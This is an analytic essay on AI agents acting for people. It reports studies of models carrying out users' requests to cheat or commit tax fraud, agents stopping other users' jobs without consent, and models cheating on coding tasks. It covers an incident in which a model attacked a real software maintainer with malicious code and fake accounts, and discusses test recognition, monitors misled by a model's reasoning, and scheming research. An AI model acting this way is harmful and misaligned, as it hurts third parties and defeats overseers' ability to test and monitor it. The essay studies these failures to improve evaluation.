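A human agent has interests of his own. An estate agent, for example, may want a quick sale when the owner wants a high price. The owner could deal with this in the contract if she knew everything the agent knew, but she can't listen to all his phone calls (economists call this hidden action), and she couldn't tell how good he was before hiring him (hidden information). LaCroix notes that such gaps in knowledge can cause problems even when the owner and agent want the same thing.

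In LaCroix's version for AI, the agent has no interests of its own, only objectives that people gave it and probably specified badly. This is easier to accept for a system with a hand-written objective than for a language model that has learned from human writing. LaCroix's possible principals also include everyone a system affects, as well as the people who own or use it. A system can therefore have a well-specified objective, hide nothing, and still serve one group while harming another.

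For example, the US Justice Department sued the maker of a rent-setting algorithm over alleged price fixing. The company had marketed the algorithm as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". Landlords who wanted higher rents had little reason to object, but the tenants who paid those rents had not delegated any decision to the algorithm.

### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate a task to a machine. It used the die-roll task, a standard measure of dishonesty, in which a participant sees a die roll, reports the number, and earns the reported number in cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60 cents.

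The researchers randomly assigned 597 US adults to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways:

| Method | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Example data | Picked one of three sets of past reports to train the program: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
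| Goal dial | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and their honesty rates were much the same.

The 15% should be interpreted carefully because only the setting at the accuracy end of the dial counted as honest. A person who set the dial at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or 14%, and would have chosen maximum profit just as often. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, at least twice the share that random settings would produce. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead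 of sorting people into categories.

Because the researchers assigned the interfaces at random, the interface must have caused some of the cheating. Köbis and colleagues argue that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that some interfaces let them cheat without doing so. Someone who writes rules has to state that the program should report a 1 as a 6, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit never mentions lying and can tell herself that the machine chose the method.

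This doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. People may find it easier to approve a lie once than to tell it ten times. The dial may also have looked like permission to cheat, since the researchers had built a machine with a profit setting and invited people to use it. They could test this by telling people who report their own rolls that they may prioritise accuracy or profit. If those people also cheated more, permission would explain part of the effect. Under either explanation, a company that gives its customers such a dial should expect more cheating than one that asks them for rules.

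### Requests to cheat

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language. In the next study, 390 people wrote one set of instructions for a human agent and one for a chatbot. They said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, a similar share to when people set explicit rules. They did not ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than they asked of the human (p = 0.12).

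Another 975 people and GPT-4 received the instructions as agents. The human agents earned five cents for each report that matched what the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Both kinds of agent followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. However, when the principal wanted every roll reported as a six ("please cheat for the maximum"), 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The difference remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so the wording of the requests didn't explain it.

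Cheating in the die-roll task takes money only from the researchers, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the study with a tax. The 695 principals earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then wrote instructions for declaring it. Only declared income was taxed, at 35%, and the tax went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%. Principals also wanted machines to be slightly less honest than human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%.

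The human agents were strangers with a few cents at stake. An employee whose boss asks for false figures has a job to lose and may comply more often, so the difference between people and machines could be smaller in an office.

The researchers then tried to make the models refuse by adding warnings. Without any warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. The researchers wrote three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each either in the system prompt, where a company deploying the model would put it, or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations of warning and placement. The other three models still complied more often than not under every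 combination except the ban in the user's message.

In effect, the company and the user were two principals who disagreed, and three of the four models mostly obeyed the user. A user who wants to cheat won't type a ban on cheating, so the company would have to add one. It could do this automatically in every message, as the researchers did, but it would have to foresee each kind of cheating. The models were somewhat more cautious about tax, where most warnings in the user's message led all the models except Llama to report mostly honestly. The specific reminder in the system prompt had no measurable effect there.

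All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat with current models. The closest evidence comes from *I must delete the evidence* (2026), in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violence. GPT-5.2 and o3 refused in all ten runs, Gemini 3 Pro complied in nine, and GLM 4.7 complied in all ten. However, a model that refuses to hide a violent crime may still falsify an expense claim.

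*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how often models cheated on coding tasks when no user had asked them to. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of episodes, and Claude Opus 5, released a month later, in 1.7%. Because two models from the same company can differ this much, GPT-4's 93% is no guide to what a current model would do. The findings about what people request through different interfaces will probably hold for longer, because they don't depend on the model.

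### A game in which delegation helped

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game that resembles climate negotiations. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

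A player who gives a fair share of 2 units per round ends with 20 if the others do the same. If nobody gives anything, each player ends with an average of 4 units, which is 10% of 40. The group therefore does much better by reaching the target, but each player does best if the others pay for it.

When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. In another version, each person chose one of five simple programs to play for them, such as one that always gave 4 or one that gave only if the others had given enough, and 13 of 15 groups reached the target. When people set the program's responses themselves, 7 of 8 groups did.

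The number of groups is small, so even with both kinds of delegation combined (20 successes in 23 groups), chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in delegation's favour about one time in six. However, people chose generous and reciprocating programs more often than a model based on earlier human play predicted, and less often chose the program that never gave anything.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the programs worked as commitment devices. A person playing for herself may plan to give her share but stop in anger when she sees someone else give nothing, whereas a person who has delegated can't change course during the game. The machine itself may not matter much, since in earlier research they cite, people behaved more fairly both when they programmed an agent and when they wrote down in advance what they would do in each situation.

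Committing to an artificial delegate can make groups less likely to reach a shared target. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 460 people in groups of four. Each group had to contribute a total of 80 or face a 50% risk of loss. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of groups without delegation reached the target, compared with about half of those with it. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4, success rates did not differ significantly.

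In this experiment, delegators contributed in more rounds than people who played for themselves, and after their group failed, they programmed their agents to give more in a second game. But a group that ends 2 short of the target fails just as one that contributes nothing does. People playing for themselves can see the shortfall and make it up in the last round, while an agent programmed in advance may miss the target or contribute more than needed. Delegation therefore seems to make people more willing to contribute, but it doesn't reliably make groups succeed.

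Several features of the games could explain why delegation led to cheating in one and generosity in the other:

- **Other players.** Nobody else's behaviour can provoke a person reporting die rolls, so she gains nothing by committing herself in advance.
- **The price of selfishness.** Reporting a six always pays more. Giving nothing to the fund may lose a player all her money.
- **The interface.** In the group game, people chose how much their program would give in each situation. That is closer to writing explicit rules than to turning a dial, so they couldn't easily hide from themselves what they were asking for.

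An experimenter could test how much the interface matters by giving the group game a dial that runs from "protect the group" to "maximize my earnings". If the agents then gave less, the interface would explain part of the contrast.

Commitment can also leave the principal open to exploitation. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which people can choose an AI that is unable to defect. Some people are selfish, and others will cooperate if they expect the same in return. Suppose the payoffs are 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a defector whose partner cooperates and gets 0. A willing cooperator values mutual cooperation at an extra b, and she cooperates only if her partner is likely enough to do so. The required probability is

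κ = (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S)

where R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0. If b is 3, κ is 1/2. When only 30% of people are willing cooperators and nobody can tell who they are, everyone defects.

An AI that visibly can't defect removes doubt about whether its user will cooperate, so a willing cooperator who meets her will cooperate. But a selfish person who meets her takes 5 and leaves her with 0. Ao and Wu show that if the types of people who earn more become more common, selfishness spreads until nobody wants an AI that can't defect. Letting users refuse to deal with people who have an unconstrained AI can prevent this, though not in every equilibrium. The model is purely theoretical, but it gives a reason customers might not want an assistant that is reliably good to everyone else.

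### How other people treat those who delegate

People who delegate may also get worse treatment from others. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five economic games. In each pair, ChatGPT could make the decisions for one player, who still received the money, so the other player's choices always affected a real person's earnings.

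People nevertheless behaved worse when they knew ChatGPT was deciding. In the trust game, 62% trusted ChatGPT, compared with 74% who trusted a person deciding for themselves. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%, and the average offer in the ultimatum game fell from 4.81 to 4.53. Letting players personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves did not help.

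People also behaved worse when a random draw had handed the decision to ChatGPT, so this doesn't seem to have been mainly a punishment for delegating. They rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and cared less about equal outcomes when it was involved. Beliefs about how cooperative AI is can be wrong. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also ran groups of three people and three programs, and 12 of the 15 people in groups that failed thought the humans had given more, when the programs had actually given slightly more.

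When players couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, they treated that partner as well as they treated a known human, although they expected others to delegate. Players delegated 41% of the time when delegation was secret and 38% of the time when it was not. A rule requiring AI agents to identify themselves would inform the people they deal with, but it could cost the agents' users money, so those users have a reason to evade it.

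The penalty may depend on how the AI behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated with fair AI agents as much as they did with other people, even when they knew they were dealing with AI. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, people paired with ChatGPT had no such evidence of fairness when they made their decisions.

Delegating to a machine may also protect people from blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people solved puzzles that determined another participant's pay. Each could submit her own answers or delegate the task. Some could delegate to another person, and others to an algorithm with the same error rate. The affected participants stated how much they would reward or fine the puzzle solver in each case. For a wrong answer, they gave an average of about 1.30 euros to people who had used the algorithm and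 about 0.85 euros to people who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). Delegating to a human brought no significant benefit.

This is weak evidence that machines are better scapegoats than people. Feier and colleagues measured the effect of delegating, compared with not delegating, separately for each kind of agent, and did not report a test of whether the two effects differed. Participants also did not take advantage of the leniency, since they delegated to the algorithm about as often as to a person (p = 0.28). If the finding holds up, it gives managers an incentive to hand unpleasant decisions to software, unless the law holds them liable for the result.

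### One agent each, or one for everybody

In these experiments, one person's agent usually faced a person or a simple program. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when everyone has a capable AI agent and all the agents draw on the same limited resource. It compared a coordinator, which is a single agent serving all the users, with teams of agents that each served one user and could message one another.

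The table shows the results for two of the five models tested. In the computing task, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. In the software task, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a deadline that not all of them could meet. For both tasks, the score is the value of the result as a percentage of the highest value possible. In the clinic task, the score is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the patient they displaced got a new one.

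| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

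Much of the failure came from agents not acting, or acting without information they needed, rather than from agents fighting too hard for their own users. In the computing budget task, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. As in the teams that wrote the sepsis program, no agent took charge of the whole, and adding a lead agent helped. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent a message about the special request, but it had that message in view only 47 to 67% of the time when it paid.

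When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong, Opus 5 met the request in 45.5% of cases with no other change. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%. In the clinic, the Opus 5 teams rose to 95%, above the coordinator, when given firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse, but someone has to design rules for the whole group. When users bring agents from different companies to a shared workspace, there may be nobody who can.

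In the computing task, teams of GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. The score measured what the group achieved, so it rewarded agents for taking from people without their consent.

### The user and everyone else

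Alignment with the user and alignment with everyone affected are different properties, and improving one can worsen the other. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the dishonest requests, while human agents carried out 42%. If alignment meant only carrying out the principal's wishes, the human agents would count as badly aligned.

An agent might combine them by giving some weight, w, to other people's money. Suppose its user earned $10 in the tax experiment. If the agent declares everything, the user keeps $6.50 and the Red Cross gets $3.50, an outcome the agent values at 6.50 + 3.50w. If it declares nothing, the user keeps all $10. The agent will therefore declare the income only if w is greater than 1, meaning it cares more about the Red Cross than about its own user. If it counts everyone's money equally, it has no preference between declaring the income honestly and committing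 fraud.

The fraud is wrong because the user owed the money and the agent lied about it, and a sum of benefits doesn't capture either fact. Such a sum also doesn't capture what was wrong when the GPT and Qwen agents stopped other people's jobs. Many people would object to that even if the group gained overall, because nobody had given the agents permission.

Human professions usually handle this by requiring loyalty to the client within limits. An accountant looks for every deduction her client is entitled to, without weighing the client's interests against the treasury's, but she must not file a false return. An AI agent could work the same way, and its user could still trust it to take her side. Training on users' approval is unlikely to teach an agent these limits, because third parties such as the charity and the tenants don't rate its work.

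Someone has to decide what an agent may do for its user when doing so disadvantages other people. LaCroix regards this as a governance question whose answer the people affected should be able to contest. Laws already cover clear cases such as tax fraud, but not whether an assistant booking a group's dinner may overrule the one person who needs to eat early. That currently depends largely on which model the group uses and who set it up.

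## Whether an AI's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use

Suppose a shop manager gives an AI agent 300 trial orders before letting it buy stock, and the agent never overspends or misleads a seller. She concludes that it is disposed to deal honestly, so it will continue to do so when the money is real.

This conclusion goes beyond the 300 orders and depends on three premises:

- The trial orders resemble the real ones, including those where cheating would pay.
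- The agent acts no differently when it recognises that it is in a test.
- She has seen enough orders for a rare failure to have turned up.

Research on a security incident in July 2026 provides evidence on all three.

### An attack on a stranger

UK AISI was testing how well AI models could hack by having them retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, an exercise known as capture the flag. It had left the internet connected and some safety filters off to find out the most the models could do. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

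In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, the incident shows little about how the model treats people it takes to be real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (AISI, October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the run.

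During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. In some replays, they let the model continue while another program made up the websites' responses so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the task allowed it.

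After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it continued attacking just as often, and with all 16 additions it did so in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find those three runs concerning, but the fall from 25 to 3 also shows that Mythos 5 responded much more to a ban than to the facts that should have made a ban unnecessary. A test that included a clear ban would therefore have missed most of the problem.

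These results are hard to explain as an honest mistake. However, the model may have failed to consider harm during the task rather than contradicted itself. The researchers' question drew its attention to harm, but nothing in the task did. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack included any reasoning about harm to real people. As with personality questionnaires, a model's answers can be a poor guide to its behaviour.

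Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they called it harmful when asked. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). The replays also gave the other models an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned, so they don't show whether those models would start one themselves.

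Järviniemi and colleagues gave models 100 new simulated hacking challenges, each opening with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
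| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs were not yet due to end when they reached the limit on how much text the model could process.

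### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If each run independently has a probability p of failure, the probability of 300 clean runs is

(1 − p)^300

If p were 1%, this would be about 5%. A researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. (A handy approximation for this upper bound is 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs.)

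An AI that completes 300 test runs without a failure may have a true failure rate of zero, but at 95% confidence the runs can't rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that bound to one failure in a million uses would take about three million clean runs.

Even the 1% bound is optimistic, because the 300 runs were three repeats of 100 scenarios. If a model did the same thing in every repeat of a scenario, there would be only 100 separate observations. The bound would then be 3%, or up to 30,000 failures in a million uses. The scenarios also all came from one automated process, so they may share features that real situations lack.

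Test recognition can weaken the bound much more. Suppose a model suspects a test in nine out of ten runs and always behaves well when it does. Only 30 of the 300 clean runs show how it acts when it suspects nothing. If it never suspects a test in real use, the upper bound on its failure rate there is about 9.5%, or 95,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every test, clean runs can't bound its failure rate in real use, however many there are.

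The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.6%, yet it often continued the attack in the replays of the July incident. These results are compatible because GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped short in the new challenges, and Mythos 5 had already overcome many of those obstacles in the replays. Although GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, only Opus 5.5's score is much evidence of a disposition to leave strangers alone.

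Developers can get far more cases by searching records of what their models have done. After Claude models broke into outside systems during other cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

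Searching transcripts for failures assumes that the reviewer notices them. If the reviewer catches a share d of failures, finding none in n transcripts gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/(n × d). If the reviewer catches half of all failures, the bound doubles, which hardly matters when n is in the millions. But if the reviewer always misses a certain kind of failure, d is zero for that kind, and searching more transcripts doesn't help.

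### How much the situation matters

The four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 also show how a test can leave out the case that matters. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and could not be solved within its bounds. In the incidents, Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

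Anthropic then built a simulated version of such an exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In AISI's 100 scenarios, those two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The two teams counted somewhat different things, but that probably doesn't explain a thirtyfold difference. Someone who had seen only AISI's figures would have thought the two models almost safe in this respect.

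The developers make a similar point in their own defence. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that AISI's tests took place "under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and its released models have safeguards that were switched off for the tests.

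This is a fair objection to using the 60% or the 80% as a forecast, because a person who asks for help with a letter doesn't give the model a reason to attack anyone. But the incidents shared features with much ordinary work by AI agents, such as a long, difficult task, no human watching and a way to succeed by ignoring other people's interests. Nobody has measured how often Mythos 5 does something comparable when asked to cut a company's costs.

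Anthropic describes building tests that represent how a model behaves in use as an open research problem. It has added tests modelled on past incidents, but these will only partly help. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game them. A future Claude model that passes one of the new tests may have learned to respect strangers, or may only have learned to recognise that kind of test.

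### When a model suspects a test

A test can make a model look worse than it is if the model infers that the people and systems around it are simulated, because it may then do things it would not do to real ones. The test can also make the model look better than it is, since the model may behave better than usual if it infers that someone is checking its alignment.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured both in the 100 scenarios by reading the models' chains of thought, the reasoning models write before they act. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, which was true. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in under 10%.

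Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. Newer Anthropic models suspected one much more often, both while working and when asked. A model may recognise a test when asked without having considered the possibility while working, so the 2% is probably the better guide to whether suspicion affected Mythos 5's behaviour.

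It is less clear whether these suspicions change what models do. After reading transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. The newer Anthropic models suspected this more often and attacked less. OpenAI's models said more often that the tools were fake from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and attacks rose from 0% to 7% to 32%. Both patterns would be expected if suspicion affected behaviour, but the models' differences in training and ability could also explain them.

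Experiments on a single model are more informative. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 more readily admitted that its actions might do harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This shows that observation affects what the model says, but doesn't show that it affects whether the model attacks. When Anthropic edited the record of its own incident to make the internet look more real, Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point the model stopped.

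XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer Claude models did better. Anthropic suggests that better training is responsible. It found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. AISI says it can't separate the effect of better alignment from that of the models getting better at recognising tests. Both may have contributed. Anthropic's evidence also comes from a test that the model might have recognised.

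An experimenter could test one model while randomly varying how realistic each scenario looks. If the model attacked more often when it suspected an alignment test less often, its good behaviour would depend partly on that suspicion. Making a scenario realistic enough is difficult. In an April 2026 experiment listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite measures to prevent this.

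Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in UK AISI's tests. UK AISI declined to conclude that models never would, because these two might have recognised the tests and because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Models also write this during real work, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of the traffic from its staff's use of one of its models. A model that sometimes mistakes real work for a simulation may behave the same way in both.

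### Washoe and the water bird

A year before the July incident, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), also at AISI, warned in *Lessons from a Chimp* against relying on frightening stories like it. The paper examines research on whether AI systems "scheme", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend.

"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". It looked as if she had invented a phrase, although she may just have noticed some water and then a bird. The couple who trained her had raised her like a child and wanted her to succeed.

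The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded the training sessions and counted the signs, but the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for ape language research collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser. A study of models that cheat at chess counted unexpected moves as cheating, though these may just have been bad moves. In another study, models gave wrong answers when instructed to, which mainly shows that they follow instructions.

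In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems and also to let itself be shut down, then describe its wavering as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless story, such as one with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If models waver just as much there, their wavering in the original experiments is weak evidence that they resist shutdown.

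They also answer several objections:

- *One case is enough to show that a system is capable of something dangerous.* They agree that anecdotes can point to a risk, but compare them to a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. To know whether he cheats or made a mistake, one has to see whether he keeps doing it.
- *The stakes are so high that researchers should accept weak evidence.* They reply that the importance of a claim shouldn't affect the assessment of whether it is true. That is right, but people can reasonably take precautions against a disaster that they think unlikely.
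- *AI improves too fast for slow, careful studies.* They concede that the comparison with apes breaks down here, since chimpanzees were not getting better every few months, and accept that researchers should sometimes publish early.
- *A model that can scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to.* They reply that the risk is smaller if the model is fully compliant, because people can tell it what to do.

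The July incident complicates the last reply. Mythos 5 was trying to capture the flag, as instructed, and had no evident goal of its own, so it was not scheming in the usual sense. But it still attacked a stranger, and in three replays it did so despite being told not to.

By Summerfield and colleagues' standards, the AISI study is strong on repetition and comparison. It replayed the incident 225 times for each of ten models and varied what it showed the models. It is weaker on interpretation. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it favoured conclusions that would let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer, such as inferring that he must be an AI because his project contained a file for an AI coding assistant. Every invalid argument supported the view that he was simulated.

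This one-sidedness isn't strong evidence of a motive. The maintainer was real, so a model that had made an innocent mistake would also have had to defend it with bad arguments. Mythos 5 produced more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence because a lack of ability doesn't explain it.

Anthropic came closer to a proper control when it investigated its own incident. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Being in the middle of the task evidently changed how the model interpreted the evidence. But the fresh copies presumably hadn't seen the instructions, which said there was no internet access, so the original model's trust in those instructions could explain part of the difference.

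Reading too much into a model's words can also make the model look better than it is. In July, Anthropic said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's words and actions fit several explanations, examining its inner workings may help researchers choose between them. Someone watching a poker player can't see whether she is calculating odds or studying her opponent, but the developer of a language model can record every number the model computes. Working out what those numbers represent is much harder.

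One method is to train a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal numbers, called activations. Researchers might collect activations while the model processes statements it treats as true and statements it treats as false, find a pattern that separates the two, and look for that pattern when the model outputs the claim that a person is simulated. They can also strengthen or weaken a pattern and see whether behaviour changes. If weakening the pattern that accompanies suspicion of a test makes a model behave worse, but weakening unrelated patterns does not, its good behaviour probably depended on the suspicion, even if its output never mentioned a test.

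Analyses of activations added only a little to Anthropic's assessment. They weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

Researchers train a probe on cases where they already know the answer, then have to assume that the pattern it learns means the same thing in cases where they don't. A probe trained to detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested might respond to any text that resembles an exam. Summerfield and colleagues make a related point about studies in which models sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. A model can do this without recognising when it is being tested itself, just as a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without detecting whether its own computer is indoors.

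Probes rely on an assumption much like the one behind behavioural tests, that the test resembles use. But probes can fail for different reasons than behavioural tests do, so a conclusion is more credible when both support it. Outside researchers often can't check whether both do, because companies rarely give them access to the activations of their best models.

The chain of thought is easier to read, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it, but it is incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues cite research in which a hint changed a model's answer, but the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 20 to 30% of the time. The chain of thought can also be misleading. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which review the reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment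 as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### METR's review of the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines these kinds of evidence to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The argument rests on claims about ability (the models probably can't do much in secret), disposition (a severe hidden fault that affects all their behaviour is very unlikely) and safeguards (these would probably limit the harm from other faults). One limitation the report lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

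The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its argument but not check the evidence behind it. They also had less access to information than Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators.

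Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. A company with a veto is more likely to suppress criticism than praise, so the reviewers' criticisms of the report are more credible than their agreement with it.

The first part of Anthropic's argument, that the model has limited ability, gives a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on its disposition. A model that can't carry out a complex attack without being noticed won't do so in use, whatever it is inclined to do and whether or not it recognises tests. The evaluator still has to assume that the model isn't hiding its abilities, and has to repeat the work for each new model, because a more capable one may no longer have the limits that made its predecessor safe.

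## Whether findings about study participants hold for everyday users

Experiments on people, like tests of AI systems, can produce results that don't hold outside the study. A result has external validity if it also holds for people, systems, situations and times other than those studied. Researchers usually want to apply their results to everyday users of AI, but participants are often people who answer surveys for money, their choices may have no consequences for them, and a session may last only minutes. The developer may also have replaced the AI they used by the time the result is published.

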